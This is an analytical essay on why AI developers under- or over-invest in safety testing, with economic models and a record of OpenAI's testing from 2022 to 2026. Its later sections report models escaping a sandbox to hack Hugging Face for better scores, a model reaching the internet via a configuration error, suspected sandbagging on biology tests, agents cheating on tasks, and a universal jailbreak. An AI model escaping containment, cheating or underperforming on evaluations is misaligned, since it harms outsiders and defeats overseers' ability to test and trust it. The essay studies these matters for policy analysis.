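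The project came too late to give the DNA companies early access to the design tools, which were already public, so anybody could have tried the same thing before Horvitz did. The companies still benefited from early warning of the attack, because they could install patches before most people knew about the weakness. IBBIS wants to make such warnings routine by giving AI developers a way, before they publish a discovery, to tell the people who need to respond.

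Microsoft also had a reason to do this work. Wittmann said that offering a solution helps to avoid a "knee-jerk reaction" that would stop people from using AI design tools for good. A company that wants to keep developing such tools benefits from being able to point to a working defence. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have a similar interest in DNA screening more generally, and The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that they signed an open letter asking Congress to make it compulsory. Screening would protect the public, but DNA companies would have to operate it.

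### Helping people judge what they read

For public information, Ovadya proposed "contextualization engines". Many people who see a misleading post don't know what to type into a search engine. A contextualization engine would start from the post, image or message and give people the background they need to judge it, such as where it came from, who is behind it and what informed people have said about it. They could then decide what to believe, and nobody would have to remove the post.

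Language models suit parts of this job because they can summarise many sources and answer follow-up questions. But they can also invent a source or state a falsehood confidently, so a useful tool needs the mix of institutional experts and product builders that Ovadya suggested for his resilience incubator. A consumer-protection agency would know from complaints which scams are spreading and which genuine bank messages look suspicious, while a product team would know how to put a warning where people will read it before they send money.

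Experiments suggest that models have the basic abilities. In a 2024 study in Science by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. Also in 2024, Fred Heiding, Schneier and others sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received a personalised email written entirely by AI, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. When the researchers tested language models at detecting phishing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught well over 90% of the phishing emails with few false alarms.

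These results support the assumption that a model that can deceive people can also help protect them. But the volunteers in the conspiracy experiment had agreed to a long conversation, which most people who come across a false claim will not do. And a detector that does well in a test can still annoy people with false alarms in an ordinary inbox, where scams are rare.

Suppose a bank's tool catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags only 1% of genuine messages. If one message in 1,000 is a scam, then 100,000 messages contain 100 scams, and the tool catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 genuine messages, so fewer than one warning in eleven is correct, and customers may learn to ignore all the warnings. A field trial would have to measure both how many scams the tool recognises and whether customers lose less money. There seem to be few published trials of this kind, in which an institution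 uses a language model and researchers compare its customers with a control group.

### The classroom exercise

AI could also harm schools, and students already use chatbots for research and writing. In the summer of 2025, Columbia University's Technology & Democracy Initiative and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming workshop at TrustCon, a conference for people who work on online safety. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes it as a tabletop exercise in which safety staff, campaigners, academics and regulators played users in two scenarios, one with a history assistant for students called "Ask the Historian" and one with a virtual therapist.

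One participant falsely told the historian that Sigmund Freud was afraid of spiders, and the model carried the claim into its later answers. A teacher might catch this error in a single piece of homework, but a student who relied on the assistant every day could absorb many like it. In the therapy scenario, a participant pretending to be depressed asked for the tallest buildings in New York, and the chatbot supplied a list. Another model kept to appropriate limits in English but offered unrequested advice on infidelity when the conversation switched to Spanish.

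Weedon and colleagues recommend testing in several languages and paying more attention to context, and the workshop taught people how to turn results into recommendations for companies. But nobody used the exercise's findings to build a defence for schools. Teachers might, for example, have worked with product designers on a version of the assistant that checks the premise of a student's question before answering it, and then tried it with a class.

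The workshop is also limited as evidence about schools. The participants were adults imagining how students and patients might behave, and Weedon and colleagues give examples but no failure rates. Their most useful observation about incentives is that some of the harms did not match anything companies look for when they try to reduce their own risks. A developer could therefore have a good red-teaming programme and still have little reason to address those harms.

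### Money for societal resilience

Developers have given some money to institutions that AI might affect. In May 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, mainly to teach voters and vulnerable groups about AI. Its first recipients included an AARP programme for older adults and the democracy institute International IDEA. Such grants may help people recognise deception, but teaching people about AI does not use the model that creates the danger to build a defence, and the fund did not offer early access to new models. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged a far larger sum, $25 billion, but this covers curing diseases as well as what the foundation calls AI resilience.

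No developer appears to have published results from a programme that gave schools, election offices or consumer agencies an unreleased model so they could prepare defences. The nearest example is a bank in Project Glasswing that used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer, but Anthropic chose the project's partners to protect software.

### Why software security has so much more evidence

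Anthropic and its partners have counted thousands of flaws, and outsiders can check some of those counts in a public ledger. In biology, the main evidence is one study of 72 proteins and the work that followed it. For public information and schools, the evidence comes from experiments and workshops, and little of it shows what happened when an institution used a defence.

Part of the gap exists because results are easier to check in software than in biology or public information. A programmer can run a suspected exploit on a spare computer and see within minutes whether it works. Nobody should make thousands of possible toxins to find out which are poisonous, and a trial of scam warnings needs many people, several months and a reliable measure of their losses.

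Secrecy explains more of the gap in biology. The DNA companies had patches long before the Science paper appeared, so other fixes may exist that nobody has announced. But the field is also small. IFP, a US think tank, counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

A shortage of people to make repairs does not seem to have held biology back in this case. The makers of a few screening tools patched the first weakness in a week or two, whereas many open-source maintainers are still working through reports from Anthropic. Biology had a small group of companies with staff responsible for screening, and other companies could be reached through a consortium. Public information has no equivalent, because no single organisation maintains people's trust in messages from their bank.

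Commercial interest probably matters most for public information. Many Glasswing partners were potential customers for the defence, whereas a school may buy a chatbot but is less likely to pay a developer to study how chatbots affect education. This fits Ovadya's claim about weak incentives, but results are also hard to measure, so the evidence would be thin even if developers were eager to help.

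## Why developers would underinvest: the economic models

The record of violet teaming outside software security is too thin to tell whether developers lack a reason to do it or only a way to measure it. Economists instead imagine companies that care only about profit, then calculate how much testing those companies would do. The answers depend heavily on the assumptions, so it helps to start with a model simple enough to check on a calculator.

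### How long a profit-seeking developer tests

Suppose a developer could release a finished chatbot today. Each further week of testing costs it c, mostly in delayed sales. If a serious flaw gets through, people suffer harm worth H, and the developer bears a share s of that harm through lost customers, lawsuits and fines. The chance of missing the flaw after t weeks of testing is p(t). The developer chooses t to minimise its own expected cost, ct + sHp(t). Somebody who cared about everyone's losses would minimise ct + Hp(t).

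As an invented example, let c be $30 million, H be $2 billion, and p(t) be 0.2e^(−0.25t). An untested chatbot then has a 20% chance of causing the harm, and each week of testing removes about 22% of the remaining chance. At first, testing reduces expected harm by $100 million a week (0.25 × 0.2 × $2 billion), but the developer saves only its share s of this. It should keep testing until its own saving falls to the $30 million that another week costs, which happens after 4 ln(100s/30) weeks. If this number is negative, the developer doesn't test at all.

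| Share of harm the developer bears | Weeks of testing | Chance of missing the flaw | Cost of delay | Expected harm to everyone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 20% | $0 | $400m | $400m |
| 50% | 2.0 | 12% | $61m | $240m | $301m |
| 100% | 4.8 | 6% | $144m | $120m | $264m |

A developer that bears 10% of the harm has made no mistake when it skips the test. Testing for 4.8 weeks would cost it $144 million in delay and save it $28 million. Everyone together, though, would be $136 million better off. (Zero weeks means no delay for testing. The developer may still notice flaws in the ordinary course of building the chatbot.)

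The result changes if part of c is business that the developer loses to rivals. Suppose this accounts for $20 million of the $30 million. The rivals gain what the developer loses, so society loses only the other $10 million a week, and the best testing time for society rises from 4.8 weeks to about 9.2. The developer still loses the full $30 million a week, so it would stop testing after 4.8 weeks even if courts made it pay for all the harm.

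Delay also costs customers, who go without a better product, but the developer doesn't bear that cost. If customers lost $25 million a week in value, beyond the price they would have paid, delay would cost society $35 million a week and the ideal testing time would fall to about 4.2 weeks. Lost business alone therefore doesn't prove that developers test too little.

### Harm to people who are not customers

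The share s is likely to be smallest when the victims have no dealings with the developer. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, compare AI to a car with faulty brakes, which can injure pedestrians as well as the driver. They expect AI to have many victims like the pedestrians. For example, when courts use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, a bias in the software hurts the defendant, who did not choose or buy it.

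It is also hard to hold any company liable for some of these harms. If people gradually stop trusting what they read online, no single developer caused it, and the loss is too diffuse for anyone to sue over. Askell and colleagues add that future generations can't penalise a company. They mention that Microsoft asked governments to regulate facial recognition, since safeguards may cost a company more than they earn if it can't be held liable for misuse.

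In the worked example, a developer that tests at all stops 4 ln(1/s) weeks too early, where s is the share of the harm it bears, however large H is. The gap is 2.8 weeks when the developer bears half the harm and 9.2 weeks when it bears a tenth. The gap matters most for disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a flaw could do $200 billion of harm and the developer is worth $20 billion, s can't exceed 10%. The developer would test for 14 weeks instead of the ideal 23.

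A developer may not pay for all the harm it does even to its own customers, because customers can't inspect a complex AI model and so can't easily refuse to pay for an unsafe one. Developers can also misjudge their own products. If the developer in the example believed the chance of a serious flaw was 5% instead of 20%, it would expect the first week of testing to save at most $25 million, and would release the chatbot immediately even if it had to pay for all the harm.

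### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and only the winner's project matters. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

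Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. But with n evenly matched teams, the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

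safety = μ/(en)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the enmity is only 0.5, the two teams take no risks at all, while five teams still have a 60% chance of disaster.

These teams cut safety even though a disaster is the worst possible outcome for them. So making a developer bear more of the harm may not be enough if it also fears losing to a rival.

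Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. But Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. They also found that additional teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then unlikely to be weak enough to gamble.

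Commercial AI development differs from this model in an important way because no single release ends the competition. Askell and colleagues think it may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, but they expect a similar temptation to trade safety for speed if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. To see why in the worked example, suppose two developers each bear half the harm from their own chatbot, and one takes $20 million of business from the other for each week it releases earlier. Each week of testing also costs a developer $10 million, whatever the other does. The table gives one developer's expected cost.

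| | Rival tests for 6.4 weeks | Rival tests for 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests for 6.4 weeks** | $104m | $192m |
| **Developer tests for 2 weeks** | $53m | $140m |

Whatever the rival does, the developer saves about $52 million by testing for two weeks. The rival makes the same calculation, so both end up paying $140 million when they could have paid $104 million. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. A pact to test for 6.4 weeks would help both developers, but that is still less than the 9.2 weeks that is best for society.

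Drug companies also gain by selling early, but they still test their drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of unsafe drugs. They also doubt that being first is always more profitable. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If so, the $20 million in the example would be smaller, and developers would have less reason to rush.

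### Tests that fall behind the models

The worked example assumes that a week of testing always removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, examined what happens when that fraction varies. They arrange tests along a scale of danger and give each level a detection rate, which measures how well the tests at that level work. Evaluators then estimate how dangerous a model is by the most severe danger that any test has detected. The estimate can be too low, because tests can miss dangers, but it can't be too high, because the researchers assume no false alarms.

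If a model has crossed a threshold that its developer considers unacceptable, the chance that the tests fail to show this is e^(−R), where R is the detection rate added up over every level of danger between the threshold and the model's true level. In one invented scenario, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With evenly spread but fairly weak tests, evaluators have just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing even when the model reaches 10. If the tests thin out above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to design harder ones, the chance rises to 40%.

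A detection rate of 0.5 per level reproduces these results. In the first case, R is 5 × 0.5, or 2.5, and e^(−2.5) is about 8%. In the second case, the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, so R is 0.5 + 4 × 0.1, or 0.9, and e^(−0.9) is about 41%.

Bova and colleagues describe two ways testing can fail. Evaluators can underestimate the danger by a growing margin as models improve, or they can notice much too late that a model has crossed the threshold. Funding only one kind of test doesn't solve both problems. Evaluators who test only for today's dangers are unprepared for the next model, and those who test only for a distant threshold get no warning that models are approaching it.

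Competition can cause both failures. In one simulation, developers pay for good tests at first, then spend less and less on new ones as the rewards for faster releases grow. The early tests work well for a while, so the estimates look increasingly accurate. Then the models outgrow the tests, and the estimates suddenly become far too low, possibly just when people trust the tests most.

In the worked example, suppose dangers become harder to find, so testing removes risk at half the original rate. For a developer that bears half the harm, the first week of testing then saves about $25 million, which is less than the delay costs, so the developer goes from two weeks of testing to none. The ideal is still about four weeks. If better tools, such as an automated attacker, instead doubled the original rate, the same developer would test for 2.4 weeks and halve its chance of missing the flaw, from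 12% to 6%. A developer that bears only 10% of the harm still wouldn't test.

The main uncertainty is whether anyone can measure detection rates. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR, and concluded that the rates would be hard to work out from them. They also assume that all dangers can be measured on a single scale, which is difficult for dangers as different as hacking skill and the ability to deceive evaluators.

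### Not looking for what you would have to disclose

A developer may be worse off for having found a flaw in its model. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares two rules for companies that can pay to learn how risky their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, because it may not have tested. If disclosure is mandatory, a company must publish whatever it finds, but it can still avoid having bad results to publish by not testing.

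Suppose half of all products are safe and half are risky. A company earns $100 million if customers know its product is safe, $20 million if they know it is risky, and $50 million if they know that nobody has tested it. If companies must publish their test results, a company that tests has an equal chance of earning $100 million or $20 million, for an average of $60 million. The test is therefore worth $10 million to the company, since it would earn $50 million without one.

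Suppose instead that companies may withhold their test results, and half of them test. The products without a published result then include every risky one that a company tested, so two in three are risky, and such a product might earn $40 million. A company that tests will earn $100 million if the result is good and $40 million if it hides a bad one, for an average of $70 million. It would earn $40 million without testing, so the test is now worth $30 million. A company will therefore run a $20 million test only if it may hide a bad result.

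Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Under mandatory disclosure, customers learn everything companies know, but companies may test less and so know less. Mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could also make companies do the right amount of testing, but regulators seldom know enough to do so. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

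The difference between the two rules disappears under strict liability, which makes a company pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers then know they will be compensated, so they have no reason to care about the test results. Under negligence liability, a company pays only if it took too little care, so careful companies pay nothing and the problem remains.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the product harms the people who buy it. But a business that buys a chatbot may not care much whether the same chatbot helps scammers, so the developer would lose few sales by publishing that flaw. Its reluctance to test for such flaws would have to come from the threat of regulation, lawsuits or bad press. In the worked example, suppose a developer that bears half the harm would lose $300 million by disclosing a flaw, even after repairing it. Finding the flaw would then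 save it $700 million instead of $1 billion, and it would test for about four days instead of two weeks. If disclosure cost $400 million, it wouldn't test at all. For this reason, Singh and colleagues worry that companies forced to publish would run fewer or easier tests.

### Why defences are harder to pay for

Red teaming at least improves something the developer sells. When red teaming stops an email assistant from leaking files, the developer's customers benefit and its rivals' customers don't, so the developer can charge more or win business. Violet teaming often benefits everybody, including people who aren't the developer's customers.

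If securing a free software library would cost $20 million and save each of the 20 companies that use it $5 million, the work would be worth $100 million in total, but no company would pay for it alone. Even if all 20 agreed to contribute $1 million each, any one of them could drop out and still use the secured library. This is the usual problem with public goods, and it gets worse when the benefits are spread over millions of people, as with reliable information about an election.

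A developer can avoid the problem if it can sell the defence, as Anthropic could to many of its Glasswing partners. A bank might pay for a tool that warns its customers about scams, because the developer can refuse to supply a bank that doesn't pay. An election office would probably pay less, even if the public gained more.

Violet teaming also requires a head start, which is expensive. If a developer gives a new chatbot to a consumer-protection agency three months before release, and each week of delay costs $30 million, the head start costs $390 million. The developer can reduce this cost by selling access to selected customers in the meantime. But if a rival releases an equally capable chatbot after one month, scammers can use the rival's chatbot. The agency then loses most of its head start, and the delay the developer paid for protects few people.

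A good scam detector also catches messages written with other companies' chatbots. This makes it more valuable to the public than a fix to a single product, but not to the developer, which would not have had to pay for scams run on its rivals' models. The developer pays the whole cost of building the detector, while its competitors get some of the credit for safer technology.

### The case that markets reward safety

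The argument so far depends on s being small, but there are good reasons to think it sometimes isn't. Askell and colleagues set out the standard economic ones. If customers prefer safe products and can tell which ones are safe, they will pay less for unsafe ones or refuse to buy them. Unsafe products also damage a company's reputation and invite regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years should take this into account.

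Reputation can make a developer care about people who never buy anything from it. If a scandal over scam emails would cost it $1 billion in lost business, then it bears half of the $2 billion harm in the worked example, and it will test for about two weeks. The share can exceed 100%. A ridiculous picture may do little harm but cost the developer far more than that harm, which would lead to too much testing for that kind of failure. However, reputation has this effect only if people find out what went wrong and whose model was responsible. The victim of a scam email usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it, or which one.

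Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but they use it as a worst case because most other motives, such as employees' concern about what they are building, favour safety. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can make them more so.

Competition may help too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider whose language model several competing firms build into their products. In its example, the firms are travel agencies, and one of their chatbots might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over fees. The agencies then decide how much safety work to add, and finally compete for customers. Safety work means collecting more training data, for instance by red teaming. More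 data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

In this model, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take bookings from its rivals. The agency benefits, but much of its gain is a loss to the others. According to Tsoy's formulas, five agencies would each reach a level of safety about 50% above the one that is best for their joint profits. (This assumes that the provider does little safety work itself, that the similarity of the agencies' products is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that doubling the data halves the cost of accidents.)

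But competition also leaves each agency with less profit to protect. On the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's safety by about 17%. So five competing agencies are safer than a cartel of five would choose to be, but less safe than two competing agencies.

Maximum industry profit is also a low standard, since it ignores what happens to customers. Tsoy uses a second standard, market welfare, which adds the customers' benefit from the products but leaves out any direct harm they suffer in accidents. With the same similarity of 0.5, agencies invest more than the level that maximizes market welfare only when there are more than seven of them. An appendix adds the direct harm to customers, which can raise or lower the ideal level of safety. It can lower the ideal level because safer chatbots are cheaper to run, so agencies use them more and expose customers more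 often to the accidents that no training can prevent.

The favourable result applies to the agencies, and the developer is in the position of the provider. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little. Its safety work helps every agency, but it can bargain for only part of what that work is worth to them. The agencies would pay for more if they acted together, but each negotiates separately. This is a small public-good problem, even though all the agencies are paying customers. In the main model, the provider also has no liability for accidents. If a regulator merely moved some of the agencies' liability to the provider, the provider would recover the money through higher fees, and safety spending would stay the same.

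Several other assumptions limit how far the result applies to Ovadya's claim. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the agencies are alike and that AI isn't useful enough to let one drive the others out of business. Nobody in the model chooses a release date, so there is no race. Harm to outsiders matters only if it leads to fines or damages the companies' reputations. Like the other papers, this one is theoretical and contains no data on what companies spend. It supports Gillespie and colleagues' view that businesses will pay to avoid embarrassing product failures, but it gives little reason to expect a developer to protect people who receive scam emails.

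### What developers should test for most

These models imply that developers will test hardest for failures that hurt their paying customers and least for harms to outsiders. Researchers could check this prediction against evidence.

In the worked example, testing is worthwhile only if the developer itself stands to lose more than $600 million, because below that, the first week of testing saves less than $30 million. Suppose two flaws would each do $2 billion of harm. The first leaks customers' files, and the developer would bear 60% of the cost. The second helps scammers, and the developer would bear 5%. The developer would test for the first flaw for about 2.8 weeks and wouldn't test for the second at all. It would delay the release to test for the second flaw only if the scams would do more than $12 billion of harm.

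The comparison has to be between harms of similar size, because a developer may test for a very large harm even if it would fall mostly on outsiders. Developers do test whether their AI models can help people make biological weapons, for instance. If such a weapon would do $100 billion of harm and the developer would bear only 1% of it, the developer still stands to lose $1 billion, and in the economic model it tests for two weeks. The right amount, given all the harm, would be about 20 weeks. Such tests therefore don't refute the prediction, which is about how much a developer tests in proportion to the harm.

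Testing time alone may also hide the difference. Developers can run several tests at once, so if a release is already waiting 2.8 weeks for the leak test, testing for scams during those weeks adds no delay and costs only the testers' pay. A developer might then test for both flaws but assign more people to the leak, fix it first, and release on time even if the scam test had found something. A comparison should therefore include staff, repairs and decisions to hold a model back, as well as the number of weeks.

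According to the race models, developers will also test for less time when a rival is about to release a similar AI model. If developers test just as long under that pressure, or hold models back as readily for harms to outsiders as for equally large harms to customers, something other than profit is probably influencing them, such as their employees' consciences.

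## How much testing developers have done before release, 2022 to 2026

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society groups. Of these, 98% agreed with the statement that developers should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. But the statement didn't specify how long a red team should get, or whether a developer should delay a release so that the team could finish, so people who worked for developers could agree with it without committing their employers to much.

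The economic models of those harder decisions predict that developers will test for less time when rivals are close, and will test hardest for failures that hurt paying customers. Most of the evidence for checking these predictions comes from OpenAI. Its staff and testers have talked to reporters, and the company has written at length about its own delays in 2026.

### From months to days

OpenAI's outside experts began attacking GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. Later reports describe much shorter tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing OpenAI employees, that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff but denied that the company had cut corners.

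In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that short tests had become normal. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that evaluators had days, sometimes less than a week, to test OpenAI's models, compared with six months for GPT-4. A current tester called this "reckless", and some researchers inside OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also reports that testing time fell from months to days. Both articles rely on the Financial Times, so they don't confirm its report independently.

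OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's new rules for dangerous capabilities. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the story, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a tracked area, such as biology or cybersecurity, until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A developer could meet this condition after three days of testing or after three months.

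OpenAI has published a great deal about its tests of the 2026 releases, but apparently not how long the tests took. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the September release. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, went through the card for the November release and listed its outside evaluators. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a dispute over the model OpenAI released in April.

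| Release | Reported testing time | Who tested | How well confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six to seven months | OpenAI and more than 50 outside experts | OpenAI confirms that the experts started in August 2022 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About a week | OpenAI staff, for the tests in the report | Employees' accounts in the Washington Post; OpenAI denies cutting corners |
| OpenAI models, early 2025 | Days, sometimes under a week | Staff and outside testers | Unnamed testers' accounts in the Financial Times; OpenAI says its tests became more efficient |
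| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Apparently unpublished | OpenAI, outside red teamers, the UK's AI Security Institute | OpenAI alone vouches for the final safeguards, according to Transformer |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apparently unpublished | OpenAI, the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Gray Swan | OpenAI's own account |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Apparently unpublished | OpenAI, the AI Security Institute, Irregular, SecureBio, Sequitur Research | OpenAI's own account, as thezvi summarises it |

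The times in the table measure different things. The six months for GPT-4 run from when the first outside experts joined to the launch. The week for GPT-4o covers OpenAI's own final tests, but outside red teamers had been working on versions of that model since early March, according to the system card OpenAI published later. Counted from when outside experts joined, testing time fell from six months for GPT-4 to a little over two months for GPT-4o, which is still a large drop.

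OpenAI's explanation about efficiency is plausible in principle. If better tools doubled the rate at which testing removes risk in the worked example, a developer that bears all the harm would stop after 3.8 weeks instead of 4.8, and its chance of missing the flaw would still fall from 6% to 3%. But for one week of testing to give as much protection as 26, the tests would have to work 26 times as fast. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red may reach that speed for prompt injection, where a program can check whether an attack has succeeded, but are less likely to reach it for biology, where experts have to judge the answers. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities had come to light only two months into the work.

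A model that differs little from the previous one also needs less testing. Developers now release models more often, too. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and at this pace it could not spend seven months testing each model unless it tested several generations at once.

### What the tests of 2026 could establish

The tests of GPT-5.5 show that what happens after testers find a flaw can matter more than how many days they spend testing. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that red teamers at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that outside red teamers had confirmed the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But Transformer reports that the institute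 could not properly test the final configuration, so the only public evidence that the fix worked is OpenAI's own statement.

The institute can get far more access than an ordinary tester. When it examined safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. A small team with this access can find in days what might take outsiders weeks. The team still needs to repeat its attacks on the version that customers will use.

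OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra extensively. In one jailbreak test, half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to create training data. Another test let attackers adjust to the model's answers over several turns and counted the model as safe only if it withstood every attempt, which is a stricter measure than an average success rate.

The last stage before Astra's release seems to have been hurried, however. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that a new wave of red teaming with the company's latest automated attackers was under way. Two days later OpenAI released the model and reported new rounds of such attacks in the system card. On 9 September it added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. On 22 September it corrected some health scores because it had misconfigured the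 test. OpenAI was therefore still checking and explaining its results after customers had the model, though the edits don't mean that Astra was unsafe.

Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities gave conflicting results. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own tests showed a slight decline on high-level tasks, while two outside testers differed: Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both improvements and declines. He suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. That is a guess, but OpenAI did report more signs that the model recognises tests than it had seen in GPT-6 Astra. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had already warned in the *International AI Safety Report* that models' ability to recognise tests was making reliable testing before release harder. A week of testing may therefore reveal less than it did in 2023, which would be a reason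 to test for longer.

Good tests also go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model, without its public safeguards, succeeded in all 12 attempts. The result became public about two weeks after the launch, and might not have changed OpenAI's decision to release the model, since the company already rated its cyber capability as "Critical", the highest level. But it is an example of the problem Bova and colleagues modelled, in which models' capabilities outgrow the tests.

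### Scores for developers and scores for models

Outsiders who grade developers mostly have to rely on what the developers disclose, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would do badly. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in an edition of its AI Safety Index. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as help with bioterrorism. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. The grades predate all 2026 releases.

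Written safety plans have become more common. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, although most of their commitments were voluntary. These plans don't show how much testing the companies have done. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies.

Gray Swan's tracker is much newer and has reports on 78 model releases, but it scores the models, not their developers' procedures. For example, it measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. OpenAI may have tested for cheating more thoroughly than Google did, or its training may have produced less cheating to begin with, but the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

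### When OpenAI stopped work

OpenAI's shortened tests in 2024 and 2025 are consistent with putting speed first, but its behaviour in the second half of 2026 is harder to explain that way.

In July, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks for the test. The models then escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers run such tests, and searched for data that would raise their scores. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling the models "rogue", because they were pursuing the task OpenAI had given them. She added that few people understand the limits of sandboxes.

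In the economic models, testing takes the developer's time and money but harms nobody. In the Hugging Face incident, the test itself harmed an outside company. A developer that tests dangerous capabilities for longer without better containment could therefore put more outsiders at risk.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the work on Astra. It held back its larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. OpenAI says it also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

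A similar failure followed within weeks, on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A pause like this can prevent accidents, but it doesn't add testing, because the evaluations stopped too.

The best evidence that a test result stopped a release comes from GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirmed that the company had held the model back to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's commercial loss was probably limited, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra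 and could buy the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on 17 November, between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

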